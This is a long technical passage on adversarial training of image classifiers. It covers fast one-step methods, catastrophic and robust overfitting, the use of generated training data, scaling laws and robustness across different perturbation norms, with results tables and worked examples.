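Free training takes full-size FGSM steps, yet it produces networks that resist PGD, which plain FGSM training had failed to do. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference, because Free training never starts its attack from the unaltered image. Their method, usually called Fast adversarial training or FGSM-RS, draws a random start and takes one step:

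δ₀ ~ Uniform(−ε, ε)

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε )

This is the K = 1 case, with two pairs of passes per batch. Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from competitions in fast ordinary training: 16-bit arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises from zero to a peak and falls back. With these techniques applied to every method, they got the following results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts:

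| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Fast, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Fast, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Fast, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The step size matters because of the clipping. With α = 16/255, a positive step takes even a value that started at −8/255 to the upper limit, so every perturbation ends at the edge of the budget, as in plain FGSM. With α = 10/255, about three-eighths of the values stop short of the edge, so the network trains on a wider range of perturbations.

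Wong and colleagues concluded that Fast training was as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy was comparable to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but 4.6 points lower than in Wong and colleagues' own PGD-7 run. Fast training reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, while Free and PGD-7 training each needed about 17. On ImageNet at 2/255, it matched Free training's robust accuracy (43.4% against 43.3%) in 12 hours instead of 52, although its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

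The robustness from Fast training is not an effect of gradient masking, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues used an exact verification method on small networks and proved 96.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.0% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to PGD during training. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy instead falls gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains.

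*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat run that saved the network more often, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% over 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means the directions agree and 0 means they are unrelated.

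A one-dimensional example shows how a single step can go wrong. Let t be the distance, in brightness steps, that the attacker moves an image along the FGSM direction, with a budget of 8. Early in training the loss rises almost in a straight line, so the worst point is at t = 8, where FGSM lands. Now suppose that the loss has bent into a hump:

L(t) = 0.2 + 0.5t − 0.0625t²

The slope at t = 0 is still positive, so FGSM jumps to t = 8, where the loss is 0.2, the same as on the unaltered image. The loss peaks at t = 4, where it is 1.2 and the probability of the correct class has dropped from 0.82 to 0.30. PGD with steps of 2 reaches t = 4 and stops, because the slope there is zero.

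*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) reports this pattern in a real network trained with FGSM at 8/255. After the collapse, the network's accuracy dropped sharply under an FGSM attack of size 2/255 but was still high at 6/255. The network was robust to perturbations of particular sizes but not to those in between.

Training doesn't restore the lost robustness, because the attacked images at the far side of the hump are already easy for the model to classify. Pan gradually moved the parameters from an average of recent values, which was robust, to the collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% in relative terms.

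A developer who tests only with FGSM will see nothing wrong, because accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises above clean accuracy, as it also can with label leaking. A short PGD attack may also miss the problem. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the network was failing against PGD-10. The simplest precaution is to run a longer PGD attack on some held-out images during training and stop when accuracy under that attack drops. Wong and colleagues reached 38.9% robust accuracy with plain FGSM training by stopping early, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

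### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign in 2020 to keep the loss from bending. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

where η is random noise within the budget and λ sets the strength. On a straight slope the two gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1, and the penalty is zero. In the example with the hump, the gradient reverses beyond t = 4, so the cosine there is −1 and the penalty is 2λ.

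GradAlign works, but it is slow because training has to differentiate through the gradients. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same networks and settings. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 94 minutes, about three times as long as Fast training and not much less than the 117 minutes PGD training took. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took about 10 hours, longer than PGD training's 8.

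Teymourian and colleagues get a similar warning almost free of charge. Their measure, PertAlign, compares the gradient used to create the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training can obtain from passes it already makes. In one CIFAR-10 run it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Their training method, SORA, uses a related measure to shorten the attack step when the loss bends:

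α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁) )

Here g is the gradient before the step, p is its sign, g′ is the gradient after the step, and α₀ is a constant of 0.02. If the gradient doesn't change, the fraction pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ is 1 and SORA sets the step limit to its maximum, 16/255. If the gradient reverses completely, the fraction is −1 and the limit shrinks to about 2.5/255. SORA then draws a random step between zero and this limit for each pixel value.

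### N-FGSM

De Jorge and colleagues took a cheaper approach in 2022. N-FGSM starts from stronger noise than Fast training does and leaves out the clipping:

x′ = x + η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)), with η ~ Uniform(−kε, kε) and k > 1

With k = 2, α = ε and a budget of 8/255, a single pixel value can change by up to 24/255, three times the budget. The training images therefore lie at many distances from the originals, which makes it harder for the network to learn to resist only one size of perturbation.

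In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM and Fast training both took 32 minutes, and N-FGSM had higher accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (47.8% compared with 43.1%). But the noise doesn't prevent collapse on every dataset. On PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM, compared with 35.5% for SORA. They searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

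### The quadratic upper bound

You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss. Let f(x) be the network's logits. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature is never greater than ½. Taylor's theorem then gives a limit on the loss at the attacked image:

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))ᵀ ∇_f L(f(x)) + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Training minimises the right-hand side. The first term is the loss on the clean image, the second estimates how much the change in logits raises that loss, and the third penalises any large change in logits. The gradient in the second term is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, so it needs no extra backward pass.

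For example, suppose there are two classes, the clean logits are (2, 0), and the attack changes them to (1, 1). The three terms are 0.127, 0.238 and 0.5, so the bound is 0.865, while the actual loss is 0.693. If the attack instead changes the logits to (0, 2), the bound is 2.60 and the actual loss is 2.13, so the bound becomes looser as the attack gets stronger.

The bound applies only to the δ that the attack found. If a single step misses the worst point in the budget, the bound says nothing about that point. This may be why the results depend on the attack used with it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, You and Lee report these accuracies under AutoAttack:

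| Training | Usual loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 43.3% | 38.5% |
| GradAlign | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| N-FGSM | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| PGD-10 | 48.3% | 49.9% |

The bound made Fast training worse. It improved the robustness of the other three methods by 1.6 to 1.8 points but lowered their clean accuracy somewhat. To recover part of that accuracy, You and Lee also tried moving gradually from the bound to the usual loss during training. With N-FGSM, this barely changed clean accuracy and reduced the robustness gain to 1.4 points.

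### Where one-step training matches PGD

Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the parameters during training, improves robustness considerably. Pan and Yao used it for all the one-step methods, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that also uses it. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row shows a method that Pan tested later under the same rules.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes (CIFAR-10) |
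|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 |
| Fast | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |

At 8/255, the best one-step methods match PGD training on small images in about half the time or less, while the older ones are 1 to 7 points behind. Pan helped develop the benchmark and both of the leading methods, so independent tests would be useful.

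Pan's method penalises differences between the clean and attacked logits, and has a safeguard against collapse. If PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, training resets the parameters to their running average, which usually stays robust for longer. The result is sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, final accuracy was 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points, but 7.9% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset one epoch later. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, compared with none of the four that used it, though Pan notes that so few runs can't rule out a high failure rate.

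For other budgets the evidence is thinner. You and Lee trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at four budgets, with these results under AutoAttack:

| Budget | Fast | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| 8/255 | 43.3% | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| 12/255 | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.8% |
| 16/255 | 12.9% | 35.0% | 24.5% |

At 4/255 even Fast training nearly matches PGD, as expected if the loss is close to linear over short distances. At larger budgets Fast training falls far behind, while N-FGSM appears to beat PGD. That lead is doubtful for two reasons. In You and Lee's main experiment, N-FGSM reaches only 45.2% at 8/255, almost 4 points less than in this one. Also, their PGD attack used ten steps of 2/255, which can move a value by at most 20/255, so at a budget of 16/255 it may have been too weak to train a robust network.

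On larger images, even a budget of 4/255 can be difficult. Shafahi and colleagues used that budget on ImageNet, where Free training was 4.5 points behind two-step PGD.

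## Overfitting, extra data and scale

Trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images alone, small networks reach only about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, whichever of the previous section's methods they use. Robust networks do much better on attacked versions of the images they trained on. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, measured the gap for one of the best CIFAR-10 networks, using the version of PGD that forms the first part of AutoAttack:

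| | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.15% | 93.27% | 5.9 points |
| Robust accuracy | 93.44% | 73.87% | 19.6 points |

The network can therefore resist the attack, but much of its resistance doesn't carry over to new images, even though it also trained on millions of generated images.

### Why robustness takes more data

In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved for a simple model that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of d numbers:

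x = y·μ + noise

Each entry of μ is +1 or −1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The learner can estimate μ by averaging y·x over n training examples and use the result as the weights w of a linear classifier. Each weight is then the corresponding entry of μ plus a random error with standard deviation σ/√n.

Let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and the L∞ budget ε = 0.5. After a single training example, the errors in the weights have a standard deviation of 5, much larger than the true weights. But the errors mostly cancel over 10,000 terms. On clean inputs, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is correct 99.996% of the time.

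An attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in the earlier linear example, and here the errors don't cancel because the L1 norm ignores signs. The average weight has a size of about 4.07, and the attacker can subtract 0.5 × 4.07 × 10,000 ≈ 20,300 from a margin of 10,000. More examples shrink the errors:

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
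| 1 | 4.07 | 99.996% | About 0% |
| 4 | 2.15 | Almost 100% | About 29% |
| 10 | 1.51 | Almost 100% | About 99.6% |

With perfect weights, robust accuracy would be almost 100%. Accuracy and robustness don't conflict here, unlike in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, and the only obstacle to robustness is a lack of data.

When the errors dominate, the weights have an average magnitude of about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack succeeds unless n exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². One example is enough for clean accuracy if σ² is at most a small multiple of √d. At that limit, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

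Whether robustness requires extra training data depends on how the data are distributed. "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" shows that in a second data model, where every input value is +1 or −1, a classifier can avoid needing the extra data by first rounding each value. Tramèr and colleagues found that the same trick works on MNIST.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that long adversarial training makes networks less robust on new images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the error rate on test images attacked with PGD-10 fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error rate on attacked training images kept falling.

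Clean test error kept falling over the same period, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have kept training. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and photographs of house numbers, and under L2 as well as L∞ attacks.

Fitting the training data closely is not always harmful in theory. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their artificial data, one patch contains a signal μ and the others contain only noise. Under suitable conditions, the network reaches almost zero loss on attacked training data, and its robust test error is at most

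exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch, τ is the L2 budget per patch, and SNR is the signal's length divided by the typical length of the noise. A strong signal makes the bound tiny, but the bound becomes useless as τ approaches the length of the signal. The curves from Rice and colleagues suggest that ordinary CIFAR-10 training at 8/255 does not meet these conditions.

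### Stopping, averaging and perturbing the weights

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network regularly during training and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none of these alone clearly beat early stopping. The held-out images should not come from the test set. In some smaller experiments, Amini and colleagues chose the best version by its accuracy on attacked test images, which slightly inflates the score.

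Penalties on the weights may still be worth tuning. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues show in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* that, for two-class problems with scarce data, the type of penalty matters more as the perturbations grow.

Weight averaging, which Pan and Yao used in their benchmark, updates a running average of the parameters after every training step:

θ_avg ← 0.995 · θ_avg + 0.005 · θ

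The last 138 training steps make up half of this average, so it smooths out the jumps from one batch to the next. The developer uses the averaged network and discards the unaveraged one.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images:

min over θ of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(θ + v, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The change v has its own budget. In each layer l, its length may be at most a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights, ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖. A typical γ is 0.005, so if a layer's weights have a length of 20, v can have a length of at most 0.1 there. For each batch, training does the following:

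1. Attack the images with PGD as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and move the weights the permitted distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights and take the training step with this new gradient.

Weight perturbation steers training towards weights around which the loss is flat. Suppose two settings of the weights both have a loss of 0.30 on the attacked training images, but changing the weights by 0.5% raises the loss to 0.90 for one and only 0.35 for the other. Both score equally well under the PGD training objective, but the second scores better under weight perturbation. Wu, Xia and Wang found that networks with a flatter loss had a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images.

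They measured these accuracies under PGD-20 for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.8% | 44.4% |
| PGD with weight perturbation | 55.4% | 54.7% |

Weight perturbation almost eliminated the decline in robust accuracy late in training and also raised the peak. It adds one forward-backward pass per batch, bringing the total from 11 to 12 with ten-step PGD.

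### Unlabelled and generated images

In the Gaussian model above, one labelled example gives a classifier that is almost always right on clean inputs. That classifier can label further inputs, and averaging over these makes the weights robust, so the extra data don't need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a version of this in 2019 and applied the idea to photographs. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar images from a large web collection, and adversarially trained a new network on both sets. The new network has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a later one that also used weight perturbation has 60.04%.

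Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the extra images can be artificial. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They trained the model only on CIFAR-10's own training images, generated up to 100 million new ones, and reached 66.1%. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better diffusion model and reached 70.69%.

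The generator was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, so its images can't contain information from any others. But they provide many plausible variations, which make it harder for the network to memorise individual training images.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images in training. They trained the same transformer for 1,000 epochs each time, drawing on a pool of 50 million generated images:

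| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Robust and clean accuracy both rose by 17 points. Once the generator exists, training on the real photographs as well adds almost nothing. However, Wu and colleagues always tested the network from the end of training. The network in the first row had trained on the same 50,000 images 1,000 times, so early stopping would probably have narrowed the difference.

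### How much compute buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks to find out what drives progress in adversarial robustness (*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023). They varied the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps, whether training used weight averaging, and whether it used a million generated images. The choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference when training used no generated images. Adding generated images made these choices matter less and network size matter more.

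They then took the best network at each level of training compute and fitted a curve:

accuracy under AutoAttack = 50.86 × compute^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01 ≈ 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute multiplies them by about 9. Debenedetti and colleagues note that ordinary training gains much more from extra compute. The curve can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed 100% accuracy. Their networks also spanned only a hundredfold range of compute.

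Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more generated images and modelled the ingredients separately:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images, which includes both attacked and clean images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on images from seven generators, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

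The fitted curves give the best way to divide a compute budget between network size and dataset size. With good images, ten times the compute should go to about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst generator, it should go to about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many images, because adding poor images helps little.

By this standard, the 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its dataset. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same compute, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the original. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on 500 million images and reached 73.71%, 2.1 points above the smaller network. By their own formula, this took about seven times as much compute as the smaller network. The curve from Debenedetti and colleagues predicts a gain of about 1.4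 points, so the two studies give similar estimates of how slowly robustness grows.

Even with perfect generated images, the fitted scaling law levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their largest training run, which used a little over 10²¹ operations, and a better algorithm or architecture would change the curve.

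### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling near 90% came from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network with 73.71% accuracy under attack. The people got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that did not fool the network, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

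The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. An altered picture of a horse, for instance, could look like another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The usual assumption that permitted changes never alter what a picture shows apparently fails for about 7% of the test set at 8/255 on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The exact share is uncertain because only three people judged the images, and they also misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack. The attacks also targeted a very robust network, and earlier research had found that such attacks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks do. Even so, 100% is probably not a sensible goal on this benchmark.

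The remaining gap is still real. People read most of the images that fooled the network, and 79.49% is well below 96.46%.

### MeanSparse and the CIFAR-10 record

MeanSparse makes a trained network more robust without further training. Amini and colleagues pass the training images through the network once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel (the outputs of one filter) just before each activation function. The network then replaces every value within ασ of the mean with the mean and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if μ = 0.2, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, every value between −0.05 and 0.45 becomes 0.2, while 0.5 stays 0.5.

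The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The effect depends on α. For one CIFAR-10 network, α = 0.25 raised robust accuracy from 73.87% to 74.74% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but α = 0.5 lowered both.

MeanSparse raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. The table shows how the best scores at 8/255 have risen. Peng and colleagues' 2023 network used a modified architecture, and Wu and colleagues' network was a large transformer trained for 10,000 epochs.

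| Network | Year | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.1% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 93.3% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.8% | 74.97% |
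| Amini and colleagues | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Every network after the first used extra images. In July 2026, MeanSparse was still the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench data that Bunzel analysed. The data include no models published after 2024, so a higher score may exist elsewhere.

The latest record is less certain than the earlier ones. MeanSparse makes the gradient zero inside the flattened band, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients. They therefore ran further tests on a small CIFAR-10 network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse with α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes to values MeanSparse would erase. It reduced accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the 51.6% of the network without MeanSparse.

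Another result suggests that the masking is mild. When MeanSparse was added to a network without adversarial training, accuracy under an attack at 8/255 stayed at 0%. Strong masking would have made even this network look robust. But the adaptive attack relied on gradients that vanish inside the band, instead of the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used to break similar defences. The gain in the record is only 157 test images, so a modestly better attack could erase it. The highest score would then be 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues achieved with an ordinary transformer and nothing added after training.

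### Training at ImageNet scale

ImageNet models have also become much more robust since the early attempts. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein reached 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 4/255 with a modern convolutional network. They started from a normally trained network, used strong data augmentation (random changes such as crops and colour shifts), and replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with several small overlapping convolutions.

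Architecture and training recipe make a large difference at this scale. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists four ImageNet networks, all trained against three-step PGD. A ResNet-101 with a short training schedule scores 42.2% under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Swin-L, a transformer with over four times as many parameters, was trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation and scores 62.3%. Because model size, architecture and training all differ, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

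AdvXL, from 2024, scaled adversarial training much further, to transformers with up to a billion parameters and web collections of up to about a billion images. To limit computation, most of the training used small images and weak attacks, and a short final stage used full-size images and stronger attacks. The largest model reached about 71% on ImageNet, 11 points above the previous record. MeanSparse, applied to Swin-L, had reached 62.12%. Scale has recently brought larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although AdvXL also added real photographs from outside the dataset, which the CIFAR-10 networks trained on generated images did not have.

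### Does ordinary data bring robustness?

AdvXL attacked its web images during training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether large datasets help in ordinary training, without such attacks. It tested 36 models, each trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against visible changes such as coloured geometric patterns, noise, blur and altered artistic styles. The attacks used no gradients and did not limit the size of the changes.

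The average attack success rate, in percent, followed

55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives about 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest, which has 18,000 times as many images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate by 3.2 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. Larger models tended to have larger datasets, so these figures partly measure the same thing. Curation also mattered, since the best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did no better.

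These results concern visible changes that take no account of the model. They don't show that ordinary data protects against PGD.

### How far robust models remain from human vision

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like nothing to a person. They started from random noise and changed it by gradient steps until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9. After collecting many such images, they measured in how many directions the images varied:

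dimension = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions of variation. If the images varied equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the result would be 10.

The set of real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class has a dimension of about 10, out of a possible 3,072. The set of images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class has a dimension of about 3,060. The images it confidently classifies as cats can therefore vary in almost every possible way, so one of them lies close to any given photograph. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, but even the best had dimensions of about 250. Most of the images still looked like noise, although a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

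Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until this dimension falls to the human level. The correlation fits that claim but doesn't establish it. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to the starting noise, so its collected images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The high measured dimension is therefore partly a result of the network being easy to fool, although it is supposed to explain why the network is easy to fool.

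*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* directly compares models with people. The researchers used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, such as one that one model classified as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for each picture they saw. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, but matched that of each of the four models tested only 49% to 51% of the time.

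The average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two models must agree with any answer. None of the four consistently agreed with people, which is more informative. The researchers also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to create the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

These disagreements don't contradict the models' robust accuracy, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs. Adversarial training keeps a model's answer constant only within the perturbation budget around each training image and doesn't directly constrain its answers on pictures further away. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

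## Attacks and image changes that were not trained on

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the changes in one perturbation set, but attackers can use changes outside that set, and ordinary fog or blur usually falls outside it too. The training gives some protection against these other changes, though for a few kinds it makes the network less robust than one with no defence.

### Larger budgets

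The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) had a margin of 0.80. An L∞ attack of size ε lowers that margin by 3.5ε, so the classifier stays correct until ε reaches about 0.23, regardless of the budget used in training. Deep networks also keep some protection beyond their training budget, but it is hard to predict how far that protection extends, as Durgule's tests on two clothing classifiers showed.

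Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes at L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, then attacked each network at six sizes. They scored each network by dividing the sum of its six accuracies by the sum of the best accuracies adversarial training had reached at those sizes. A score of 100 means the network matches specialised training across the whole range.

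An ordinary network scored 7.3. Training at 1/255 raised the score to 46.4 and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Training at 16/255 raised it to 89.1, but clean accuracy fell by 12 points. Training at 32/255 lowered both the score and clean accuracy compared with 16/255.

### From L∞ to L1 and L2

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the sizes of all its changes, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|. The usual L1 limit on CIFAR-10 is 12. Within that limit, an attacker can change 12 of an image's 3,072 numbers by the whole brightness range, which is about 32 times the L∞ limit of 8/255. If the attacker instead changes all the numbers equally, each can move by only about one brightness step.

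A network with perfect L∞ robustness at 8/255 would also resist every L2 or L1 attack of size up to 0.031, because no pixel value can change by more than the perturbation's L2 or L1 norm. This guarantee is very limited, since the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is 16 times as large and the usual L1 budget is about 380 times as large.

Extending L2 results to L∞ attacks can also require a much larger budget. In their 2026 analysis of transformers, Zhang and colleagues enlarge it by a factor of up to √d, where d is the number of values. For a whole CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

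Two linear classifiers show what L∞ training overlooks. The worst L∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as before, but the worst L1 attack concentrates on the largest weights and lowers it by at most ε times the largest one. Suppose that each classifier's absolute weights add up to 1, but one spreads them evenly over all 3,072 inputs and the other over only 12. If the brightness range leaves room for the full changes, the attacks can lower the margin by these amounts:

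| Attack | Weight on 3,072 inputs | Weight on 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.144 |
| L1, 12 | 0.004 | 1.000 |

L∞ training penalises both classifiers equally, although the second is 256 times as sensitive to an L1 attack.

In some problems, no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. In that problem, an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.6 can reverse the 100 weak features but not the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature between +1 and −1, but spreading the same budget over the weak features moves each by only 0.02.

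Suppose the classifier receives an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1. It could be a +1 example after the L∞ attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack. The two inputs are identical, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always answering +1.

The conflict is milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide CIFAR-10 networks against either L∞ attacks of size 4/255 or L1 attacks of size about 7.8. The L∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy under the L∞ attack but 16.4% under the L1 attack. The L1-trained network had 66.2% accuracy under the L1 attack and still had 53.4% under the L∞ attack.

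### Training on several norms

The obvious remedy is to train on every norm at once. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two losses for perturbation sets S₁ to Sₙ:

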